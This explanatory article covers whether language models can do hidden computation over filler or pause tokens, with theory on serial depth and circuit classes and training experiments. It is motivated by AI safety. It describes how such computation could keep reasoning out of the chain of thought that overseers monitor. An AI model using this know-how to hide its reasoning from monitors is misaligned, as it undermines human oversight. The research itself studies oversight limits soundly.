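# Filler tokens as hidden computation: which language models can use them, and from what scale

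## What are filler tokens, and how could they help a model think?

A filler token is a meaningless piece of text, such as a dot or the next number in a count, that a language model processes between a question and its answer. A language model is a program that continues text, and tokens are the units it works in, such as words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) treats filler as meaningless because the same fixed sequence follows every question, so it cannot carry information about any one of them.

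Interest in filler tokens comes mostly from AI safety. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and human overseers can check this text, called the chain of thought (CoT). If a model can also do useful computation over a row of dots, some of the work behind its answer won't appear in the text they read. The models of 2023 gained almost nothing from filler, but many stronger models since then answer somewhat more questions correctly with it.

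### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers; Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, has 94. In each layer, an attention step brings information to each position in the text from other positions, and a small neural network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the position's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

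After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token. A forward pass is a single run through all the layers, ending in one new token.

In attention, the vector at position *k* depends only on the vectors at positions up to and including *k*, as *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains. Each position computes a key, which is roughly a label for what it holds, and a value, which is the content it can pass on. A later position compares its own query with all the earlier keys and takes in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. New tokens never change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the system can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them, as *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) describes.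 In a standard transformer, work done at one position can reach another only through this cache or through the tokens themselves.

### Three ways to answer one question

Take "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", a question from the experiments of Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. A model can answer in three ways, which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, drew side by side:

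- It gives 128 at once (a no-CoT answer).
- It writes "Mozart died at 35, and 35 plus 93 is 128" and then answers.
- A row of dots follows the question, and then it answers.

Each dot has its own position, so the model computes a separate vector for it in every layer, even though the dot itself contains no information about Mozart. At the input to the first layer, that vector is the same whatever the question was. From the first attention step onwards, it can take in information from the question, so a dot after the Mozart question can end up with different numbers from a dot after a question about tungsten. The model stores the dot's keys and values in the cache, where the answer position can use them.

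Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. It could retrieve 74 at one dot's position and 6 at another, then add them in a higher layer at the answer position to get 80. The architecture allows this, but experiments are needed to show whether a given model does it. Goyal and colleagues pointed out that a model might instead skip over the extra tokens, or do worse because the empty tokens drown out the informative ones.

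### A worked count

If we count one computation for each layer at each position, a model with 60 layers does 30 × 60 = 1,800 computations when it processes a 30-token question. Adding 100 filler tokens brings the total to 130 positions and 7,800 computations, more than four times as many.

That comparison actually understates the change. The fifth token of the question has no access to the 25 tokens after it, and only the last token has the whole question in view. So only 60 of the original 1,800 computations can draw on the complete question. With the filler there are 101 such positions and 6,060 such computations. (Filler placed *before* the question has none of this advantage, and Brauer and colleagues found that it gave no gain on their tasks.)

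However, the longest chain of dependent steps, called the serial depth of the computation, is still 60 layers. A computation in layer 20 can use only results from layer 19 and below, at its own position or an earlier one. Passing a result from one dot to the next therefore uses up a layer, just as passing it upward at the same position does, so no chain can be longer than 60 layers, however many dots it includes. In Goyal and colleagues' terms, these extra tokens add width but not depth.

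Written reasoning differs from filler because each token the model chooses is fed into the first layer of the next forward pass. If the model takes 60 layers to reach "35", the next pass can start from that result and has 60 more layers to build on it. In a standard transformer, the chain of thought is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) base their argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* on this point. A hundred tokens of reasoning and one answer token take 101 passes, so the longest chain is 101 × 60 = 6,060 layers. The filler case has the same 101 positions, but with written reasoning each position can start from the result of the one before.

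| How the model answers | Layer-position computations | Longest chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,800 | 60 |
| After 100 filler tokens | 7,800 | 60 |
| After 100 tokens of written reasoning | 7,800 | 6,060 |

A dot also enters at the first layer, and in some experiments the model generates the dots itself. But the dot is the same whatever layer 60 computed, so it carries no result from that layer back to the first.

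"Layer" is a rough unit, and a stricter one changes the picture very little. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary two-input operations and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The text length affects the depth only through its logarithm, because attention sums over all positions and a computer can add *n* numbers in about log₂ *n* rounds of pairwise addition. If the 60-layer model has vectors of length 8,192, the formula gives a depth of 4,440 for the bare question and 4,620 with the filler. The filler therefore increases the depth by 4% and the number of layer-position computations by 333%.

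Unlike standard transformers, looped models run some of their layers several times for each token, which adds depth by itself. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (MBaert, 2026) describes a looped design in which early steps at one position can use what late steps stored at previous positions. In such a model, the longest chain of sequential steps would grow with every added token, including filler dots. The post raises this possibility for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose cache design is not public. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

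### Pause tokens and problem repeats

A pause token is a special filler token that developers add to the vocabulary and train the model on, so that it has its own learned embedding (its starting vector). Dots already have a use in ordinary text, and a dedicated token keeps that use separate from marking a delay. It also adds few parameters, only 1,024 in the one-billion-parameter model that Goyal and colleagues trained. The software ignores the model's predictions at the pause positions and starts taking its output after the last one.

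A problem repeat is a further copy of the question, placed before the answer. Its tokens carry information about the problem, so it is not strictly filler, but it contains nothing that the first copy lacked. The repeat changes the order in which information becomes available. Another of Brauer and colleagues' questions is about the last letter in the name of the capital city of Haryana, a state in India, and it ends with the word "Haryana". In the first copy, the positions for "last letter" come before "Haryana", so nothing computed there can depend on it. In the second copy, the positions for those words can draw on "Haryana" and on whatever the model worked out about its capital, Chandigarh, the first time through. One commenter on the main study of repeats suggested that they let a model "effectively attend forward", which attention otherwise does not allow.

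### How researchers test answers without reasoning

To measure what filler does, an experimenter first has to stop the model from reasoning in words. Greenblatt (2025), *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, is the main study of repeats and uses the usual method. The model is told to answer immediately: "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." The prompt is few-shot, meaning that it shows the model solved problems before the real one, in this case ten, each with only its answer. The real problem is followed either by a line such as "Filler: 1 2 3", continuing up to a chosen number, or by further copies of the problem. Where the developer allows it, the experimenter also uses prefill, which means writing the start of the model's reply, here "Answer:", so that the model has to continue from there. For models that don't allow prefill, Greenblatt put "Answer:"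 at the end of the user's message.

Models trained to reason at length need stronger measures to stop them from reasoning before they answer. Baherwani and colleagues turned reasoning off with a setting in the interface they used to access the models. For Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model with open weights, Brauer and colleagues prefilled an empty reasoning block, so the model continued as if it had already finished reasoning. MBaert checked that each response had used zero reasoning tokens. These measures are not fully reliable for every model. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not accept prefill, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that their results for these three may be subject to selection effects, meaning the answers they could count may not be typical.

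Such a test measures uplift, which is accuracy with filler or repeats minus accuracy without them, in percentage points. A model that goes from 40% to 50% has an uplift of 10 points, although some charts show the same change as a relative gain of 25%. The comparison run uses the same problems and the same kind of prompt, but without filler in either the solved examples or the real question. Because a model mostly gets the same problems right in both conditions, comparing results problem by problem can detect differences that would be lost in noise if each condition used a separate sample of problems.

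Amounts of filler are harder to compare across studies. Greenblatt's "filler 300" means counting to 300, which may take more than 300 tokens because some models use extra tokens for the spaces. Baherwani and colleagues cut each sequence to a target number of tokens for the model being tested. Even the baseline contains some filler, because standard chat formatting puts a few empty tokens between the question and the answer.

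### What "scale threshold" can mean

The threshold for filler tokens is the point at which they start to measurably improve a model's performance. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues left open whether the ability to use them might appear "at larger scale", and people have since looked for a threshold in three ways.

One is size, meaning the number of parameters or the computing power spent on training. The parameter count is ambiguous for models that use only part of their network on each token. Kimi K2 has more parameters in total than DeepSeek V3 (about a trillion against 671 billion) but uses fewer per token (about 32 billion against about 37 billion). Outsiders usually don't know either number for the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

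Another is general ability. Greenblatt thinks there is a "relatively sharp capability threshold" for using repeats of the problem, while the improvement with filler is smoother. He measures ability by accuracy on the same math problems without repeats or filler, which is a narrow measure of general ability.

The last is release date, as in the claim that models from before 2024 cannot use filler and that Claude 3 Opus was the first to show a gain. Dates are easy to look up, but they combine the effects of size, training data and training method. They also don't cleanly separate the models that benefit from those that don't. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out well after Claude 3 Opus and beat it on Greenblatt's competition problems without help, yet only the older model showed a statistically significant gain from repeats. Both gains were under three points, so the difference between them may be noise.

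## What can filler tokens add in theory, and what can they not?

In the 60-layer example above, 100 filler tokens more than quadrupled the number of computations but left the longest chain at 60 layers. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, helps show what those extra computations can add. With enough filler, a transformer can solve any problem in a large class of problems that split into parts it can work on in parallel. Filler probably can't do the same for problems whose steps must be done one after another, though this depends on an unproved conjecture. Both claims concern inputs of unlimited length, which real questions don't have.

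### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Theorists model parallel computation with Boolean circuits, in which bits pass through a network of gates and each gate outputs one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and corresponds roughly to the number of layers in a transformer. Each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. The three classes of circuit families that matter here all require polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

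- **AC0** circuits have a constant depth, whatever the input length, and use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. They can check whether a string contains two 1s in a row: one AND gate looks at each neighbouring pair, and a single OR gate combines the results.
- **TC0** circuits also have constant depth but add threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. They can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. Gate *j* checks whether the string has at least *j* ones. If it has five, the first five gates output 1 and the rest output 0. The alternating sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 is then 1, which means odd, and an even count would give 0.
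- **NC1** circuits use gates with only two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of *n*. They can follow a ball under five cups through any number of shuffles.

Each class contains the one before it. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't compute parity, so AC0 is smaller than TC0. Most theorists also believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but no proof is known.

### Why filler stays inside TC0

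Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the model's numbers have only about log *m* bits each for a text of *m* tokens. Pfau and colleagues extended the argument to filler. Suppose the circuit for a text of *m* tokens needs *m*³ gates. A question of *n* tokens followed by *n*² filler tokens is a text of roughly *n*² tokens, so its circuit needs roughly *n*⁶ gates. This circuit is far larger, but its size is still polynomial in *n*, and its depth hasn't changed because the transformer has the same number of layers. So adding a polynomial number of filler tokens can't take a fixed-depth transformer outside TC0.

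They expected filler to help *within* TC0, on problems with many nested quantifiers. A quantifier is a phrase like "there is" or "for every", and quantifier depth counts how many of them sit inside one another. "Does this list contain three numbers whose sum ends in zero?" has depth three: there is a first number, for which there is a second, for which there is a third that completes the sum. Pfau and colleagues claimed that *n*^*k* filler tokens are enough for quantifier depth *k*, because the tokens can go through all the combinations at once. With ten numbers, labelled 0 to 9, and 1,000 filler tokens, labelled 000 to 999, token 472 would check numbers 4, 7 and 2. The answer position then only has to find out whether any check succeeded. (This is more filler than the problem needs. Attention can do part of the search itself, so one token for each pair of numbers is enough, which makes 45.)

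This argument has a gap in how each filler token is matched to the numbers it handles. For a token to handle numbers 4, 7 and 2, the model has to identify them by splitting the token's position into digits, which takes division with remainder. Pfau and colleagues conceded that ordinary positional encodings, the signals that tell a model where each token stands, might not allow this at every length. They also left open whether filler tokens could make all of TC0 solvable or only some of it.

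### How much of TC0 filler unlocks

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens, which the paper calls padding, can solve every problem in TC0 and no others.

The proof turns each problem into a logical formula and gives each padding token one possible assignment of text positions to the formula's variables. The token's residual stream records whether each part of the formula is true under that assignment, and the model evaluates the smallest parts first, working outwards one layer at a time. To evaluate a "there is" statement, a token attends to all the tokens that assign the same positions to the other variables and averages their truth values. With ten candidates, the average is 0.1 if only one makes the statement true, and the model checks whether the average exceeds 0.05.

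In the proof, a formula with *k* distinct variables needs *n*^*k* padding tokens, but deeper nesting still requires more layers. Suppose a list of 20 entries records who handed a parcel to whom, and the question is whether a chain of eight links leads from the first entry to the last. The direct formula says that there is an entry linked to the first, for which there is another linked to that, and so on, with each of the seven entries in between nested inside the one before. It needs only two variable names, used in turn, because only the current entry and the next one matter at each step, so it needs 20² = 400 padding tokens.

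A different formula requires a midpoint four links from either end, then a midpoint of each half, and then a midpoint of each quarter. This takes three nested quantifiers instead of seven, but it uses three variables at once (two ends and a midpoint), so it needs 20³ = 8,000 padding tokens. In this case, more filler does replace some layers.

The theorem applies to a slightly idealized transformer. Its attention heads attend only to the best-matching positions and average any ties, whereas real heads give some weight to every position. Real attention can approximate this at a given length, but the approximation breaks down as texts get longer. The idealized transformer also normalizes selected parts of the residual stream separately, and the precision of its numbers grows with log *n*.

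Merrill and Sabharwal had to add layers to get beyond TC0. A padded model that repeats a block of layers about log *n* times, as a looped model can, can also solve problems such as graph connectivity (whether a path joins two points in a network), which theorists believe to be outside TC0.

### Does filler strictly increase what a model can compute?

Transformers with filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that the same transformers can't do this without filler, but only under one of the two assumptions about precision that they considered.

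When each number inside the model has a constant number of bits, however long the text, and the model's vectors grow with log *n*, transformers with polynomially many pause tokens compute exactly AC0. The construction assigns a pause token to every gate and every wire of the circuit, and uses two transformer layers to simulate each circuit layer. Without pause tokens, a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the transformer. AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits than that, so pause tokens let these transformers compute functions they otherwise couldn't.

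This proof allows a separately designed model for every input length. For the case where a single efficient procedure must produce the models for all lengths, London and Kanade proved a gain only at a fixed depth and with *quasi-polynomially* many pause tokens, or 2^((log *n*)^*c*) for input length *n* and some constant *c*. With *c* = 2 and a 1,000-token question, that is about 10³⁰ tokens.

With logarithmic precision, which Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed, pause tokens again give all of TC0, but nobody has proved that the model needs them to get there. Such a proof would have to show that the circuits that simulate a transformer without pauses cannot compute some function in TC0. Those circuits need at least about *n*² wires, because attention compares every pair of tokens, but the best known lower bounds for TC0 are only slightly above *n*. The "strictly" in the paper's title has therefore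 been proved only for constant precision.

It is unclear which case describes a real model. A 16-bit number format has the same precision however long the text is, but 16 bits is also close to the base-2 logarithm of the text lengths people use, which is about 17 for 100,000 tokens.

London and Kanade then tested parity by training a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads on strings of 20 to 300 bits. When trained only on the final answer, no version beat chance at any length. So they added hints. At pause *j*, the model with pause tokens had to predict whether the string contained at least *j* ones, which is the first step of the threshold method described above. The model without pauses had to predict the parity of the bits so far at each position, since only its last token can attend to the whole string.

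With these hints, the ordinary model's accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 bits. A version whose tokens could all attend to the whole string stayed near-perfect up to 200 bits, and the model with pause tokens did better still. Much of the benefit, but not all, seems to come from having more positions that can attend to the full input. The comparison with the ordinary model isn't clean because the hints differed, and the curves average only three runs.

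### Five cups and a long list of shuffles

A ball is under one of five cups in a row. Each shuffle is an instruction to rearrange the cups, such as "swap the first and third". Mathematicians call a rearrangement a permutation, and doing one after another is composing them. The problem is to find the ball after *n* shuffles.

Tracking the ball is easy with written reasoning, because the model can write down the ball's place after every shuffle, so each step is small. Without written reasoning, the model has to fit the whole chain into its layers. It can shorten the chain by combining each pair of neighbouring shuffles into one, and it doesn't matter which pairs it combines first. Twenty shuffles become 10, then 5, 3, 2 and 1, which takes five rounds. A million shuffles take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a model with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few.

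Filler can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose each filler token checks one possible history of the ball, listing its place after each of the first 19 shuffles, against the instructions. Exactly one history matches, and applying the last shuffle to it gives the answer in a single round. However, this would take 5¹⁹ filler tokens, about 19 trillion, because each history needs its own token.

A compromise is to split the list into five blocks of four shuffles. Within a block, a history consists of the ball's starting place and its places after the first three shuffles, so each block has 5⁴ = 625 histories, and the five blocks have 3,125 in all. The surviving histories give the combined effect of each block. A second round then follows the ball across the five blocks, using another 625 filler tokens for the possible combinations of places between blocks.

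| Method for 20 shuffles | Rounds | Filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle after another | 20 | 0 |
| Combining neighbouring pairs | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks of four, then the blocks | 2 | 3,750 |
| Every possible history at once | 1 | about 19 trillion |

A round takes at least one layer and probably several. With polynomially many filler tokens, a block can hold only about log *n* shuffles, so this method needs more rounds as the list gets longer (roughly log *n* / log log *n*). A constant-depth method would make TC0 and NC1 equal, because a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. TC0 circuits can solve the four-cup problem, but the claim that filler can't solve the five-cup problem at every length depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

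The conjecture appears to be still open in early December 2026, although AI systems have been settling old problems in this field quickly. OpenAI solved 372 open problems in October, and the conjecture isn't among the three highlights in theoretical computer science that Fortnow (2026) picked out in *Open No More*. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but according to the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

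Constant-precision transformers can't solve the cup problem even with polynomially many pause tokens, and the proof doesn't rely on a conjecture. Suppose each 1 in a string of bits means "swap the first two cups" and each 0 means "do nothing". A ball that starts under the first cup ends there exactly when the number of 1s is even, so any model that can solve the cup problem can also compute parity. AC0 circuits can't compute parity, and London and Kanade showed that constant-precision transformers stay within AC0 even with that many pause tokens.

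### The dispute over serial reasoning

Brendan Long (2025), in *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, likens filler to making a model's layers wider, and chain of thought to adding more layers. Because of this limit on depth, he took Pfau and colleagues' result as evidence *against* the ability of language models to do long-term reasoning in secret. He wrote that he had been overestimating what the result implied, and he suspected that others were too.

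In general, filler tokens can't replace layers in a standard transformer. London and Kanade proved a version of this without relying on a conjecture. They showed that for every fixed depth, there is some greater depth at which constant-precision transformers with polynomially many pause tokens can solve problems that the shallower transformers can't solve with any polynomial number of pause tokens.

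Long's conclusion about secret reasoning is weaker, and he conceded some of its weaknesses himself. Some frontier models have over 100 layers, which leaves room for a good deal of hidden serial work even without filler tokens. Many serial procedures also have parallel versions. If step two depends on the result of step one, a model can compute step two for every possible result at the same time and then discard all but the one it needs, as the filler tokens do in the cup example.

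A reply under Long's post took this further. A model might normally need more than three layers for some step, but only three if it could spread the parts of that step over many filler positions. It could then use the saved layers for the next step. So filler could let a model solve more problems that look heavily serial, even though its maximum depth stays the same. The reply added that filler won't help if even the shortest possible chain of steps is longer than the model's layers allow.

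The cup example supports this reply. A model with enough layers for only three rounds can't finish 20 shuffles by combining pairs, but it can finish them with 3,750 filler tokens if training has taught it the method. Long is right about the maximum depth, but a model that uses many layers on each step runs out of layers on problems well within the limit of what its depth allows, and filler can help with those.

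How much it can offer depends on the number of possible intermediate results. A ball has five possible places, so covering all of them is cheap. The year in which Barack Obama's wife was born depends on who she is, and no prompt has room for a filler token for every person she might be. Another commenter pointed out a further difficulty. In a single pass, the layers that identify Michelle Obama have to come before the layers that recall her birth year. If the model happens to store the two facts in the wrong order, extra positions don't change that order. With written reasoning the order doesn't matter, because her name goes back in at the first layer. (Tests on such multi-hop questions come later.)

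Another objection to Long was that filler adds a logarithmic amount of depth, because attention has more positions to sum over. This is true only if one measures depth in elementary operations, as Sheffield and colleagues do, rather than in layers, and the amount is small. By their formula, doubling the length of the text adds one operation per layer. In the 60-layer model, that adds 60 operations to the 4,440 for the bare question. Doubling that total would take about 2⁷⁹ tokens.

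The model also can't use those extra operations for arbitrary computation, because they are all part of adding up a weighted average. This helps with counting the 1s in a string, but doesn't let a model look up one fact and then use it to look up another. TC0 already allows for the depth that comes from this adding, since a single threshold gate can count any number of inputs.

### Why the theorems don't predict results on short problems

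All these results describe what happens as *n* grows without limit. For any fixed maximum length, the classes no longer differ, because a large enough table of answers solves every problem in constant depth. Even without such a table, a model may reach its limit only on very long inputs. If each round of combining shuffles took three layers, a 60-layer model could do 20 rounds, enough for about a million shuffles. The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ is therefore no reason to expect a model to fail on a question with four or even forty steps.

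The positive results are just as hard to apply. For a 200-token question, *n*² is 40,000 filler tokens and *n*³ is 8 million, but experimenters typically add a few hundred at most. London and Kanade acknowledge that a model may need orders of magnitude more pause tokens than input tokens. A frontier model that improves when it counts to 300 is therefore unlikely to be running anything like the constructions in these proofs. The theorems also require a correct answer to every instance of a problem, whereas a gain of a few points can come from something simpler, such as a second attempt at a fact that the model only partly retrieved the first time.

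Theoretical estimates for models of a given size can also be badly off. Pfau and colleagues mention one that implies a transformer with 10 million parameters could find three numbers that sum to zero in lists of up to 10,000. Their own 34-million-parameter model, trained without filler, had trouble with lists of about a dozen. The estimate concerns the best weights that could exist, and training may never find them. Training also missed a possible solution in London and Kanade's parity experiment. The pause tokens could carry out a simple threshold method, but the model did no better than chance until the researchers added hints that spelled out the method's first step.

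## What training teaches a model to use filler tokens?

Training can fail to find a solution that a transformer is capable of, but two ways of teaching models to use filler tokens have worked, both on small models. One mixes pause tokens into the training text from the start, and the other starts with written reasoning steps and then replaces them with filler. Methods that need less compute, which add filler only late in training or reward correct answers after filler, have produced small gains or none.

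### Pauses from the start of training

Language models usually train in at least two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of general text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on examples of a particular task, such as questions with their answers. Goyal and colleagues wanted to know at which stage a model has to see pause tokens to benefit from them.

They pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English web text. For the pause versions, they inserted pause tokens at random positions, equal to 10% of each 2,048-token sequence, then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens. Both versions processed the same number of tokens, so the pause models saw about 20 billion fewer tokens of real text.

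The two versions also differ in their loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose the training text is "Paris is the capital of France", with a pause inserted after "the". At "the", the next token is a pause, and the loss skips that prediction because pauses are placed at random. At the pause, the next token is "capital", and the loss counts that prediction as usual. So the model never learns to write pauses, but it learns to predict "capital" at the pause instead of at "the", and training adjusts what it computes at the pause to improve that prediction.

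In fine-tuning, Goyal and colleagues put either 10 or 50 pauses in a row between the question and the answer, and the loss counted only the answer. They used the same number of pauses in testing. This gave them four combinations: no pauses at all, pauses only in fine-tuning, pauses only in pretraining, and pauses in both. These are the scores of the 1-billion-parameter model in percent, averaged over five fine-tuning runs, with the better of 10 and 50 pauses where both were tried:

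| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long text) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
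| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks. The reported gain on SQuAD is 18 points, although the paper's detailed scores imply 19.5. Its score rose by 8 points on CommonSenseQA but by only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. The GSM8K gain may be noise, since the scores varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points between runs.

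Pauses added only at fine-tuning helped much less. Scores rose by about four points on SQuAD and two each on CommonSenseQA and LAMBADA, but fell slightly on GSM8K and Web Questions. Goyal and colleagues also found no gain from adding 10 or 50 full stops to the input of a model trained without pauses. They conjecture that standard pretraining biases a model towards being "quick", so it can't make full use of delays introduced later.

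Without pauses in the task, the pause-pretrained model scored only two points above the ordinary model on SQuAD (the "pretraining only" column), which suggests that it isn't simply a better model. This control matters because the five runs differed only in fine-tuning, so the spread between them wouldn't reflect luck in pretraining.

However, these gains are not uplift, because they come from comparing models with different training. When Goyal and colleagues removed the pauses from a model trained with them in both stages, its performance fell drastically. Uplift measured on that model would look very large, but partly because the model had learned to depend on pauses.

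The best number of pauses depended on the task. GSM8K scores were highest with 10 pauses and fell almost to the baseline with 50, while SQuAD scores were higher with 50. Putting the pauses before the question instead of after it cut the SQuAD score from 55.9% to 44.0%, still well above the 36.4% baseline. Here, tokens in the question could attend to one another in both directions, so pauses at the front could still attend to the text after them, which they couldn't do in most current models.

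Pauses helped the smaller model less, though it might be expected to benefit more because it has less computation to begin with. The 130-million-parameter model improved on six tasks, compared with eight for the larger model, and did not show the larger model's gain on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the capacity to do enough different computations at the extra positions. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and none of the work discussed here repeats the full recipe on a frontier model.

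### Adding pauses to a finished model

Pretraining takes far more compute than any other stage, so later researchers mostly started from models that others had already pretrained. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) approximates the original recipe with less compute, for a model that predicts which item a user will choose next. It inserts pauses at 10% of positions, as Goyal and colleagues did, but trains only the pause token's embedding in this stage. Ordinary fine-tuning follows, with pauses between the user's history and the prediction.

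Others have looked for better tokens or better places to put them. *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens* (2025) compared 16 pause tokens with specially designed tokens that had the same number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 49.8% on GSM8K with the pause tokens and 55.3% with the specially designed ones. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) inserted pause tokens where the model was least confident about the next token of a training text.

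Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, compared several placements with equal numbers of pauses, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. These are its average scores on five math tests and four coding tests:

| Fine-tuning | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| Pauses between question and response | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| Pauses at random places in the response | 49.7 | 65.3 |
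| Pauses where confidence is lowest | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| Pauses between reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.9 | 67.7 |

Pauses between the question and the response, where filler normally goes, slightly lowered the math score and slightly raised the code score. This fits the weak results that Goyal and colleagues got from fine-tuning alone. Only pauses between steps improved both scores, and only when training excluded the pauses from the loss.

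The gain in math is uncertain because most of it comes from one of the five tests, AMC23, which has just 40 problems. The model went from 11 correct to 15 on that test. Without it, the average gain over fine-tuning without pauses shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.6. Still, six models from 1 to 8 billion parameters all showed a gain.

Kim and colleagues think these gains come from how the pauses change what fine-tuning does to the rest of the model, rather than from extra computation. Normally, the model has to predict the first word of the next reasoning step at the full stop that ends the current one. When a pause follows the full stop, the model no longer has to make that prediction there, and training can use the position to store information that later tokens need. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to read the numerical result of a step from the model's vector at the full stop.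 It succeeded 28% of the time after fine-tuning with pauses and 13% after fine-tuning without them.

They also found that pauses reduced forgetting. A small transformer learned one number pattern and then a second. It learned the second equally well with and without pauses, but its loss on the first was then about 1.5 with pauses and 6 without.

The best evidence for their view comes from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn rewards. Kim and colleagues had the model write its answers without pauses, then added pauses only when calculating the updates to its weights. Average accuracy was still 1.3 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 0.4 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are small, but extra computation at answer time can't have caused them. A benefit from training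 with pauses therefore doesn't prove that a model uses pauses for useful computation when it answers.

### One dot for every pair

Pfau and colleagues designed a test with an obvious computation that could be done at the filler positions. They trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter Llama model from scratch on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the question is whether any three of them sum to zero in every position, when each position is added separately and only the last digit of the sum is kept. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

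With 12 inputs there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs and 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples. As in the earlier example with ten numbers, one dot for each pair is enough. Suppose the third input is 472 and the eighth is 859:

1. In one layer, the dot responsible for this pair attends to both inputs and adds them digit by digit, which gives 221.
2. In the next layer, it looks through the list for 889, the only string that would bring every digit to zero.
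3. In a later layer, the answer position checks whether any dot found its missing input.

The model checks the pair at each of the 66 dots against the 10 remaining inputs, which makes 660 checks. These cover each of the 220 triples three times, once for each of its three pairs. The model processes all 66 dots in parallel, so the procedure takes the same few layers for 12 inputs as for six. Without dots, the model has to fit the pair sums into the positions of the inputs themselves, and the early positions can't attend to the later ones.

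Pfau and colleagues trained the filler model on a mixture in which half the examples had dots between the problem and the answer, and the other half had a chain of thought listing the pair sums in a fixed order. They tested the model only on examples with dots. They trained the comparison model on problems followed immediately by their answers, for five times as many steps.

With six inputs of three digits each, both models learned the task. With 12 inputs, the model with filler stayed at 100%, while the model without it reached 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near-random. Making each input longer had a similar effect. With only eight inputs, a gap appeared once each had six digits.

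"Let's Think Dot by Dot" tested whether the model was using the dots for computation. It froze all but the last attention layer of a model trained on problems with 14 inputs and 184 dots, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The pair method predicts roughly this result, since 14 inputs form 91 pairs and the model had about two dots for each pair.

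In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs in a list that add up to zero. A transformer could do this easily without filler if the digits weren't coded. But every digit has been shifted by one of ten codes, and only the last token of the problem identifies which one, so the model can't use the code when it first reads the list. The filler repeats the coded inputs with a dot after each one, which lets the model read the list again once it has the code. This setup combines filler with a problem repeat.

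| What comes before the answer in 2SUM-Transform | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written decoding of each input | 95.1% |
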